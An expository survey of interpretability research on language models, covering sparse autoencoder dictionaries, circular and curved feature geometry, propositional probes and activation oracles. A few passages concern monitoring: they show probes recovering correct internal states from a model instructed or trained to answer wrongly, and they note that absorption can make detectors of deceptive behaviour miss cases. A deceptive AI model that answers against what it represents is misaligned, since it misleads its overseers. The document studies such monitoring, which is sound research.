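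The robin from the bird example has the activation vector (0.42, 0.94). In this invented dictionary, the encoder and decoder use the same directions, and all biases are zero.

| Entry | Direction | Reading | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| small | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| large | (0.6, −0.8) | −0.5 | 0 |

The decoder adds up the directions in these proportions and returns the robin's vector exactly, so the rebuilding error is zero. With α = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.14. Lowering the two strengths to 0.85 and 0.45 would introduce a small error but reduce the loss to 0.135, so this kind of penalty makes strengths slightly too low. A fourth entry, "small bird", with the direction (0.41, 0.91), could rebuild the robin by itself with a strength of 1.03, reducing the loss to 0.103. The loss is therefore lower with one combined entry than with two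 simpler ones, even though both descriptions are exact.

### Three assumptions

Describing a network's features with such a dictionary involves three assumptions, which researchers often run together:

1. Each feature is one-dimensional, so a single number gives its value.
2. A weighted sum of the units, that is, a reading along some direction, approximately recovers this number.
3. The activation vector is the sum of all the features' directions, each multiplied by its value.

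Features that form circles, such as those for days of the week, violate the first. The third can fail even when the other two hold. For example, a model might store a thousand animals in a 50-dimensional space whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. Some later computations, such as looking up facts about elephants, would read along the elephant direction. Others, such as linking furry animals to allergies, would read along an attribute direction. Animals and attributes would then both be one-dimensional and linearly readable. But the animals already add up to the whole vector, and so do the attributes, so a sum of both would count everything twice.

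A dictionary of animals makes the elephant lookup simple but connects the "furry" computation to a thousand entries. A dictionary of attributes instead requires 50 connections for each fact about elephants. One dictionary could contain both sets and still rebuild the vector if all the strengths were halved, but the strengths would then differ from the values that later computations use.

One can object that the attributes are the real features here and the animals are only common combinations of them. In this scheme, an elephant and a rabbit with the same attributes would have the same vector, so a model could only tell them apart if it had a separate direction for each animal. This is a good reason to doubt that models use the scheme for every concept. But when a later computation uses the projection onto a combination of attributes, a dictionary without that combination makes the computation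 look more complicated than it is.

### Splitting and absorption

Dictionary entries resemble predicates in that each has a strength of zero on most inputs, so the inputs on which it is active form its extension. This extension depends on the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe an early example in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. An entry for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, split into three entries in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

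Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, has separate entries for tokens that start with "l" and with "L". To detect such splits, they trained a probe on the single best entry for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever another entry raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. Splitting does little harm to a predicate-based reading, since one can join the two entries with "or".

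Absorption is more serious, because the entry then fails to activate on some inputs that its label covers. Chanin and colleagues studied it using the first letters of words, because everyone agrees on the right answer. They prompted the model with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter it had to give. They then took the activation vector at that word and compared the dictionary's entries with linear probes trained to recognise each letter.

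In layer 3, one entry seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most words beginning with S but inactive on "short", where a separate entry for that word was active. The direction of the "short" entry overlapped with the probe for S only a fifth as much as the main entry's did, but the "short" entry was about five times as strong on this word, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the vector. Setting the "short" entry to zero reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than removing any other entry. After Chanin and colleagues removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect.

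| Entry | Active on | What it adds to the rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" | many words starting with S, but not "short" | starts with S |
| "short" | "short" | "short" and starts with S |

An entry can therefore have one predicate for what activates it and another for what it contributes. Automatic labels are usually based on the inputs that activate an entry, so a label for the second entry would probably omit "starts with S".

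The cause is the same as for "small bird". Every occurrence of "short" is also a word starting with S, so one combined entry can replace two. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial properties at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. When the properties occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When the second occurred only together with the first, the first entry was inactive whenever the second property was present, and the second entry combined both directions. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss here.

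They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds for Gemma 2 2B and some for two other models. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main entries are completely inactive and one other entry has by far the largest effect. None of the dictionaries for Gemma matched the linear probes at identifying first letters. Absorption matters most when someone uses an entry to detect something, such as deceptive behaviour, because the cases it misses may look arbitrary.

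### Whether a dictionary has basic entries

Larger dictionaries might still converge on a basic list. Leask and colleagues call a set of entries *canonical* if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no entry breaks down into others). They tested completeness by moving entries between dictionaries of different sizes, a procedure they call *stitching*. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 entries, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

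If adding an entry from a larger dictionary to a smaller one reduces the rebuilding error, the entry contains information the smaller one lacks. If the error rises, the entry duplicates an existing one and should replace it. Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted the entries by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. In GPT-2, entries with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error. They went from 768 entries to 12,288 in steps, adding the new entries and then swapping the duplicates. They found new entries at each step, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

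Some entries in the larger dictionaries were similar to several entries in a smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations of those entries. To separate them, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first. It split an entry for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany", "famous person" and other pieces. Those three also fit Max Planck, so at least one other piece must distinguish the two. Chanin and colleagues mention "starts with E" as a piece in the same kind of decomposition.

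The decomposition shows that the Einstein entry is not atomic, but "scientist" may not be atomic either, since someone also chose the second autoencoder's size and it is also biased towards combinations. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist. Part of the problem is that sparsity works against the reuse of parts. Researchers at Anthropic divide "distributed representation" into two ideas, *composition* and *superposition*. In composition, a blue square is represented by parts for "blue" and "square" that other coloured shapes reuse. Undoing superposition can hide composition, as with the overlarge dictionary of coloured shapes.

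### Changing the random seed

Uniqueness is easier to test, because the same autoencoder can be retrained from different random starting weights. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports 96 such runs on activation vectors from GPT-2. Each dictionary had 16,384 entries, with 64 active at a time, and all the runs used the same data in the same order. An entry counted as reappearing in another run if that run had an entry with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52 percent of entries were *stable*, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs. About 10 percent were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5 percent. Training for longer reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at around 8 percent.

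Unstable entries were active on an average of 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. Removing stable entries damaged both the rebuilt vectors and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. In the explanations used as labels, the word "substring" appeared for 39 percent of unstable entries and 11 percent of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4 percent of unstable entries and 32 percent of stable ones.

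Stability also varied with the type of autoencoder:

| Type | Average active entries | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the sum of strengths | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| Keep the 32 largest | 32 | 86% | 5% | 62% |
| Keep the 64 largest | 64 | 89% | 10% | 52% |
| Learned threshold for each entry | 58 | 88% | 3% | 62% |

The most stable type reconstructed the vectors least accurately, so a researcher who compares dictionaries only by reconstruction error may choose one whose entries are harder to reproduce.

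Unstable entries did not reappear individually in other runs, but the subspace they spanned did. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main dimensions of the unstable entries in one run and used them to approximate the unstable entries in another. This worked nearly as well as using the second run's own. Two maps can likewise locate every point equally well when one uses north and east as its axes and the other uses north-east and north-west. Something similar may happen when several features lie in a space with too few dimensions to keep them apart.

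To test whether this could produce the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space and confined 20 of them to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the entries for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism is sufficient to cause instability, but they do not claim that it explains every unstable entry in a real model. The shared subspace in GPT-2 is large, with an effective dimension of about 60 percent of the layer's, compared with 80 percent for the stable entries, so knowing that an entry lies in it gives little idea of what the entry represents.

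Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat this result as a case where an explanation may hold at a higher level while its components change. This is a problem for a predicate-based description because predicates have to attach to particular directions, so two runs that yield the same subspace can still yield different lists of predicates.

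### Dictionaries as approximations

Researchers can still use dictionaries as approximations despite these findings, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes to find one that suits the task. Unlike probes, dictionaries can reveal properties that nobody was looking for. Researchers can also keep the entries that reappear most reliably across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled entries from several runs, built a new dictionary from the most stable ones and trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary.

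How good the approximation is depends on the measure. Researchers often put the rebuilt vectors back into the model and report that it keeps over 90 percent of its performance. Suppose the model's prediction loss is 2 normally, 3 with the rebuilt vectors, and 13 with the whole activation vector replaced by zeros. The dictionary then recovers 10 of the 11 points between 13 and 2, or 91 percent. But a rise from 2 to 3 can undo most of a model's training. When GPT-4 ran on vectors rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million entries, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

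Approximate dictionaries are also better suited to explaining single examples than whole models. When directions overlap, the weights between two layers can seem to connect unrelated features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these apparent connections *interference weights* and regard them as a central obstacle to extending explanations of single examples to the whole model.

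Many researchers also believe that people find directions easier to understand than units, but few have tested this directly. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (also circulated as *Local vs distributed representations*), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested units and directions from image networks on human viewers. Standard tests of interpretability are hard to scale up to whole representations, so the study looks at how ambiguous the visual patterns for each unit or direction are. This is a sensible measure if the trouble with units is that they mix unrelated patterns.

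But a clear pattern is weak evidence that the network uses a direction. Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few dictionary entries reappeared across runs, yet automatic labels for the entries could still score highly. Bolukbasi and colleagues had similarly found that random directions in BERT seemed meaningful to annotators. Human ratings of dictionary entries are therefore more informative when raters also judge random directions and when the entries come from several training runs.

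## Features that form circles, curves and regions

A sparse dictionary gives each feature one direction and one strength. This works badly for properties whose values have a natural arrangement, such as the days of the week. Seven separate predicates, from "is Monday" to "is Sunday", are enough to identify a day, but they don't represent Sunday as closer to Monday than to Thursday. If a network places the days around a circle, the distances between them represent how close the days are.

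| Pair of days | Distance with one unit per day | Distance on a circle of radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday and Monday | 1.41 | 0.87 |
| Sunday and Tuesday | 1.41 | 1.56 |
| Sunday and Wednesday | 1.41 | 1.95 |

On the circle, "two days later" is a rotation by two sevenths of a full turn, or about 103 degrees. It sends each point (x, y) to (−0.22x − 0.97y, 0.97x − 0.22y). If Monday is at (1, 0), then Saturday is at (−0.22, −0.97), and the rotation takes Saturday to Monday. With one unit per day, the same operation needs a table of seven entries, as many as a random shuffle of the days would need.

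### Days and months as angles

A pair of numbers forms a two-dimensional feature only if it can't be split into simpler features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature *reducible* if some rotation splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or that are never active together, as with breeds of dog. A circle is irreducible. Its horizontal coordinate leaves only two possible values for the vertical one, so the two are not independent, and both are usually non-zero, so they are usually active together.

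Engels and colleagues looked for such features using sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, a larger open model. An autoencoder's sparsity penalty encourages it to describe a circle with many entries, each covering one stretch, rather than with a few entries that are active together. Neighbouring entries then point in similar directions, so the researchers grouped entries by cosine similarity. They rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time and plotted the results in the directions where they varied most. In GPT-2, this revealed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. Out of 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a combined score for irreducibility.

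They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

For the intervention, Engels and colleagues fitted a probe that maps the activation vector at the word "Monday" to a point on the circle. They moved that point to another day's position and set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. Tests with points inside and outside the circle suggested that the model uses the angle to identify the day.

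### Addition without rotation

The intervention shows that the circle encodes the starting day, but not how the model computes the answer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers rather than rotating the starting point around the circle. When asked which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. Rotation was a natural guess because small networks trained only on modular arithmetic do compute with circles.

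Feucht and colleagues located the sum in a small subspace at the last token, around layer 18. When they copied the contents of this subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from the question about August into an addition prompt, it tended to answer 14. Copying from questions whose sums were 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although the answer to both questions is September. The circle of months did not reliably appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined its inputs.

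The sum also lies on circles, but their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The numbers 4 and 14 share a position on the circle with period 10 but not on the circle with period 20. The numbers 14 and 114 share a position on all six circles, and the model did sometimes answer 114 after the copying. Steering the model along these circles worked for months, weekdays and hours, but only at ten times the normal radius, so the circles may not be the whole mechanism.

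"Add the numbers, then look up the month" describes this model better than "rotate the circle". It predicts the intermediate value of 14. It also fits the errors, most of which occurred when the answer ran past the end of the cycle, as in "two months after December". Those cases would be no harder than others if the model were rotating a circle. A circular arrangement of values is therefore weak evidence about the computation that uses them.

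### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which attention heads turn a curve. Much text in code and email archives has a fixed line width, so a model that continues it has to predict where each line ends. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, does this well, although its input contains no character counts. It has to estimate how many characters the current line has, compare that with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits.

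Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of its variance. A linear probe predicts the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985) even though the averages do not lie along a single direction. If they did, they would differ only in length, and the model's normalisation steps remove most differences in length. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart while the vectors stay about equally long.

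The curve also makes it possible to compare two counts by rotation. A simplified version gives each character two degrees of a circle. An attention head scores the match between the current count i and the line width k by multiplying their vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the products, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. If the head first turns the count forward by 16 degrees, the score is

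score = cos(2(k − i) − 16), in degrees.

The attention head's score is highest when 8 characters remain, whether the line is 50 characters wide or 80. If the model stored the character count and the line width as plain numbers, the head could only multiply them. A count of 42 would then score 2,100 in a line of 50 and 3,360 in a line of 80, even though the longer line has 38 characters left instead of 8.

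One of Haiku's attention heads rotates the six-dimensional curve of character counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Its output alone does not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but other heads use different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes the whole range. The model stores the length of the next word in a subspace nearly perpendicular to the one for remaining characters, so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

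Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the curve. Removing the six-dimensional subspace noticeably worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average vector for 42 characters with that for another count changed whether the model broke the line. The string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes, also diverted the attention of some heads. Inserting it into ordinary prose disrupted line-break prediction, as expected if these heads do the counting.

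The same mechanism can be described as a list of features from a dictionary of 10 million. Ten of these features track the count. One is active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65, and at most counts two are active. The relative strengths of the two show where the count falls between them, so ten directions can approximate all 150 positions. But the head's rotation then becomes a set of separate links between features, such as one between "the current count is 35–50" and "the previous line had 40–60 characters". These links are correct, but they do not show that one operation produces them all. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra complication of this description a *complexity tax*.

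Gurnee and colleagues still needed the dictionary to find the curve. They had started with probes but made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. Even with the dictionary, they could not tell what the entries did until they plotted activations against character counts in artificial text. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which applied the approach to publicly available models, also found entries with hill-shaped responses and reported that automatic labels often missed their role in counting. To recognize that role from passages alone, a labeler would have to notice how far along the line each active token is.

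### Distance along a curve

Researchers call such curves and surfaces *manifolds*. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) proposes a theory of how a manifold's shape relates to the concept it represents. The paper defines a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair. An all-or-nothing feature has a single value, distances in a hierarchy run along a tree, and distances between hues run around a circle.

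The theory makes two assumptions. The first is that values and directions match one to one, and continuously. The second is that, for nearby values z and z′, the cosine similarity of their directions depends only on the distance d between them:

cosine similarity = g(d²), where g falls as d grows from 0.

The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For a small step, this is approximately −2g′(0)d², where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero, so the length of the step is approximately √(−2g′(0)) times d. That factor is the same everywhere, so when many small steps are added up, the length of the path on the manifold is proportional to its length in the concept.

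The straight-line distance between two points on a circle grows more slowly than the arc between them. On the circle of days, the straight line from Sunday to Wednesday is only 2.2 times as long as the one from Sunday to Monday, while the arc is exactly 3 times as long. Judging how related two values are by the straight-line distance between their vectors therefore underestimates the larger differences.

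Modell and colleagues tested the theory on colours, dates and years. They linked each vector for a twentieth-century year in GPT-2 to its ten nearest neighbours, then measured its position by following the links from 1900. The resulting order closely matched the calendar, with a rank correlation of 0.97. They suggest that the curve bends through several dimensions because a layer can directly read only weighted sums of the coordinates. For a value z, a curve whose coordinates include z, z² and z³ therefore makes more functions of z available than a straight line does.

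The theory does not specify how to measure distance between a concept's values, so Modell and colleagues had to propose a measure for each example. This is easy for years but would be hard for democracy. The theory also allows a feature to have only seven values, in which case the "manifold" is seven points with no path between them.

### Curves in sparse dictionaries

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that can happen to curves when a dictionary has no entry type for them.

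- *Capture*: a small, fixed group of entries spans the manifold, and their strengths change smoothly along it.
- *Shattering*: each entry covers its own stretch, and few entries are active together.
- *Dilution*: many overlapping entries cover the manifold redundantly, and no small group accounts for it.

In artificial data with known circles, spheres and other shapes, allowing too few entries to be active at once led to shattering, allowing too many led to dilution, and numbers in between led to capture. Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of autoencoder on activation vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, and analysed those that explained over 85 percent of the variance. None captured the manifolds compactly. Rebuilding a manifold took many more entries than it had dimensions, which is the sign of dilution. In most dictionaries, some of the entries for calendar years responded to the last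 digit, and so became active every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

Neighbouring parts of a curve can have dissimilar directions, so grouping entries by cosine similarity, as Engels and colleagues did, can miss a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues got clearer groups by statistically modelling which entries tend to be active together and which exclude each other. Their method recovered temperature, colour and political bias without labels, as well as a scale of measurement error in scientific text that they had not been looking for. They regard the method as a workaround, because entries that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

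Curves could also explain some of the instability that Gerasimov and colleagues found across training runs, since many different sets of entries can cover the same curve. But the counting entries in Haiku were similar across dictionaries of different sizes. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the start of the line, where the count is zero, anchors these entries. A circle has no such starting point, so its entries might vary more between dictionaries.

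### Concepts as regions

Most predicates cover a range of values, not a single point on a curve. Peter Gärdenfors developed a format for such ranges in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). A conceptual space has dimensions along which people compare things, such as hue, saturation and brightness for colours. A natural property such as "red" is a *convex* region, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. The best example lies at the centre, and other members are less typical the further they are from it.

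One way to get such regions is to assign every point to its nearest prototype. The points closer to one prototype than to another lie on one side of a flat boundary, and a region enclosed by such boundaries is convex. In this invented example, animals have scores from 0 to 10 for flying, swimming and feathers.

| Animal | Flying, swimming, feathers | Distance from bird prototype (8, 2, 10) | Distance from fish prototype (0, 9, 0) |
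|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | (9, 1, 10) | 1.4 | 15.7 |
| Penguin | (0, 8, 10) | 10.0 | 10.05 |

By these distances, the penguin is only just a bird, and an unusual one. Unlike a list of examples, the region also determines how to classify cases that nobody has met, so it works as an intension as well as an extension. The classification depends on which dimensions are used. Without the feathers dimension, the penguin would be 1 away from the fish prototype and 10 from the bird prototype, and would count as a fish.

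In *On Convex Decision Regions in Deep Network Representations* (2023), Lenka Tětková and colleagues tested whether trained networks have convex regions. One measure follows straight lines between members of a class, and another follows shortest paths through neighbouring examples. They found approximate convexity in models of images, text, audio, human movement and medical images. Training a model further on a set of labels generally made the regions for those labels more convex. Classes that were more convex before this training tended to be classified more accurately afterwards.

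The result is least informative for the last layer. An ordinary classifier picks the class with the highest weighted sum, and the points where one weighted sum exceeds another lie on one side of a flat boundary, so its final regions are convex by design. Earlier layers have no such guarantee, but when a space has more dimensions than examples, flat boundaries can easily separate almost any groups, so the scores should be compared with those for shuffled labels. The result also depends on the choice of path, because the straight line from Monday to Thursday leaves the circle of days, while the path through neighbouring examples can follow it.

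In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), Kiho Park and colleagues represent "is an animal" by a vector whose length matters as well as its direction. The vectors for mammal, bird and fish are then the corners of a *polytope*, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a pyramid. Their theory also predicts that the step from a category's vector to the vector for one of its members is perpendicular to the category's vector. For example, animal could be (2, 0, 0), mammal (2, 1, 0), bird (2, −0.5, 0.87) and fish (2, −0.5, −0.87). Moving from mammal to bird changes the kind of animal but leaves the first coordinate, which marks it as an animal, at 2.

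They estimated vectors in the language models Gemma and LLaMA-3 for over 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and reported that the geometry fits the theory. Right angles are fairly weak evidence by themselves, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

The three kinds of animal in this example are equally far apart, so separate predicates lose nothing about their arrangement. The same is true of any category whose corners are all equally far apart. The seven days are also corners of a polytope, but it is a heptagon, which lies in a plane, so some corners have to be closer together than others.

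### Cutting a curve into predicates

A curve is a set of positions, so one can cut it into as many pieces as necessary and name each with a predicate, just as enough cutoffs can recover a unit's value. One drawback is the length of the resulting list. For widths up to 150, stating when between one and eight characters remain takes nearly 1,200 pairs such as "the width is 50 and the count is 42". Replacing the counts with ten broad ranges shortens the list, but a count "between 35 and 55" does not settle whether a nine-letter word fits in a line of 60.

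A richer language can replace the long list with a short statement, "the width minus the count is at most 8", just as it could use "at least 8 of" for the counting unit. But this statement uses numbers, which already have an order and distances, so it restores the structure that the separate predicates had lost.

Separate predicates also leave out which values are close together. Probes for the character count in Haiku are typically off by about 5, so the model's state for 42 characters is easy to confuse with the state for 44 and hard to confuse with the state for 140. But "the count is 42" and "the count is 44" are just two different predicates. For 150 counts, listing the similarity of every pair would take 11,175 more entries. A relation such as "comes just before" needs only 149, plus a rule for how similarity declines along the chain. For the days of the week, seven statements like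 "Sunday comes just before Monday" restore the order.

For days of the week, dividing the circle into separate regions may even describe the model better than a continuous circle does. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether positions between the days carry meaning in Llama-3.1-8B. They moved an early activation vector around the circle at constant speed. The model's later states changed little near each day and quickly in between, which suggests seven separate states.

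Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle measured continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but it was at most about 6 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. They also found that phrases such as "very rainy" had similar effects. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move along a separate time-of-day direction changed it by one to two hours.

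For an uncertain sentence such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the vector lay near the line from the centre of the circle to one of the two days, rather than in the gap between them. It lay closer to the centre when the sentence was less definite. In web text, context mostly shifted all seven days together without rotating them. Seven predicates, each with a strength, plus the order of the days would therefore capture most of what Gupta and colleagues found.

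The sensitivity test is Gupta and colleagues' weakest evidence. Part of the pattern comes from the seven day names in the model's output vocabulary, and low sensitivity may not reliably mark the states a model normally uses. When other researchers moved the vector in a late layer, the output changed smoothly, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the few layers left before the output. Days are also an easy case for predicates, because people already divide the week into seven. The study leaves colour, which has intermediate shades that often have names, for later work.

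## Decoding whole activation states into propositions and sentences

A dictionary entry or a position on a curve gives the value of one property. A list of such values omits binding, for example which of two people is a nurse and which is a physicist. Several methods try to decode more of the activation state at once, into statements, answers to questions or sets of words.

### Propositional probes

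Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, decoded facts about small invented worlds from two language models, BART and T5. In one world, the text first lists some beakers and the coloured liquids in them. Their probe averages the activation vectors at the eight tokens that state a beaker's initial contents, compares the result with a sentence for every state the beaker could end up in, and picks the best match. They therefore had to decide in advance where to look for each beaker's state and write out every candidate sentence.

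Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, build propositions from their parts instead. Each of their texts gives the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, which makes six propositions. They decode these from Tulu-2-13b, a version of the open model Llama 2, in three steps.

1. Recognise the items. For each country, average the activation vectors that go with it and subtract the average over all countries, which gives one direction per country. At each token, the probe outputs the country with the highest reading, or nothing if every reading falls below a threshold. Names, occupations and foods have probes of the same kind.
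2. Measure how strongly each item is bound to each name.
3. Give each item to the name with the highest binding score. The predicate follows from the kind of item, since an occupation can only go with "works as".

The second step relies on an earlier finding that the vector at a name has two parts. One part identifies the name, and the other acts as a tag that the name shares with its attributes. In this invented example, each tag consists of two numbers, and the binding score is the dot product of two tags.

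| | Greg (0.9, 0.1) | Laura (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| nurse (0.8, 0.2) | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| physicist (0.2, 0.7) | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The output is WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

To find the tags in a real model, Feng and colleagues first erased them. They took a text about two people and moved both people's tags to the midpoint, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then pushed one name's vector in a direction x and its country's vector in a direction y, with opposite pushes for the other person, and measured F(x, y), the average probability of the right answer. This probability rises above one half only if x and y match. The second derivative

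H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF(x, y)

records how much each pair of directions helps when one pushes along both. The 50 most important dimensions of H, out of the layer's 5,120, were enough. When Feng and colleagues exchanged the contents of these dimensions between two names, the model exchanged the two people's attributes. This also worked in texts about three people, although they had computed H from texts about two.

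The item probes were fitted only on simple template sentences. For the tests, GPT-3.5 rewrote the templates as short stories and translated the stories into Spanish. The probes' results were compared with the probed model's answers to questions about each person.

| Text | Probes: all six statements right | Model's answers: all six right |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 100% |
| Short stories | 55% | 93% |
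| Stories in Spanish | 26% | 40% |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite." | 98% | 7% |
| Short stories after the same instruction | 55% | 4% |
| Stories in Spanish, model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 9% | 0% |

Getting all six right is a strict standard. A second score, intersection over union, measures how much the decoded statements overlap with the correct ones. A single wrong country gives 5/7, or 0.71. On this score, the probes averaged 0.90 on the stories and 0.78 on the Spanish ones, where the model's own answers also averaged 0.78.

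Most of the errors in Spanish seem to come from recognising items incorrectly. The probes found the right set of names in 92 percent of the texts, countries in 88 percent, occupations in 74 percent and foods in 58 percent. If these errors were independent, all four sets would be right in about 35 percent of texts, not far above the 26 percent for complete statements. Binding still matters a great deal. When Feng and colleagues replaced the 50 dimensions with random ones, the overlap score on the templates fell from 0.99 to 0.33, the same score as assigning all six items to one person.

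### When the decoded statements and the output disagree

Feng and colleagues conclude that a model can represent its input correctly while answering incorrectly. The result from instructing the model to answer the opposite is fairly weak support, because a model can hardly give the opposite of the right answer without first working it out. The Spanish case is a better test, since no instruction in the text calls for wrong answers. The probes recovered few complete sets there, but their overlap score was 0.68, against 0.00 for the model's answers.

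The third case involves gender stereotypes. A text might state that the nurse lives in Singapore and the CEO in Canada, and that the person in Singapore is male and the one in Canada is female. When asked for the CEO's gender, the model was more accurate if the text fitted the stereotype. The binding scores showed a much smaller bias in the same direction. So the bias affects both how the model binds the items and how it uses those bindings, and a monitor that reads only the bindings would miss some of it.

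In all these texts, a statement counts as correct if the text makes it, so the probes show that the model represents what it has read, but not that it believes it. They might produce the same statements from a model that had read a lie and recognised it as one. The procedure also cannot represent negation. It assigns every country it detects to some name, so if the probe detects "Italy" in "Greg does not live in Italy", the procedure will output that somebody lives there. This is why Chalmers wants thought logs to record attitudes and complete propositions, and propositional probes supply only part of that.

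A complete state may also not exist in any one vector. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses texts in which objects go into and out of seven boxes, and trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of 100 objects. In Llama-3.1-70B, these classifiers could not recover the contents of all the boxes from the activation vectors at the last token. A decoder that reads only those vectors would therefore miss much of what the model can use, since attention can still fetch information from earlier tokens. Accuracy scores can be misleading in this task because, if an object is in one of the seven boxes, a classifier that always answers "not present" is right about the other six, or 86 percent.

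### Decoders that answer questions

To get beyond the fixed vocabulary of propositional probes, researchers have trained language models to take activation vectors as input and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, call such a decoder an *activation oracle*. It starts as a copy of the model under study. To use it, they run the original model on a text, collect vectors from one layer, and write the oracle a prompt with that layer's number, a question mark as a placeholder for each vector, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". They then add each vector to the oracle's own vector at its placeholder:

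h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here v is the vector from the original model, h is the oracle's vector at the placeholder, and ‖·‖ is length. The formula gives every added vector the same length as h, so the oracle can accept vectors from any layer. But this discards the length of v and keeps only the proportions between the features. The robin's vector (0.42, 0.94) and a vector twice as long, (0.84, 1.88), produce the same input, so the oracle cannot distinguish a "bird" strength of 0.9 from one of 1.8.

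Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. Some ask about hidden instructions, such as to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification datasets. In about 60 percent, the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones whose vectors it receives. Nobody has to label these examples, because the text supplies the answers. Training took 10 hours of processor time on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours for one with 70 billion.

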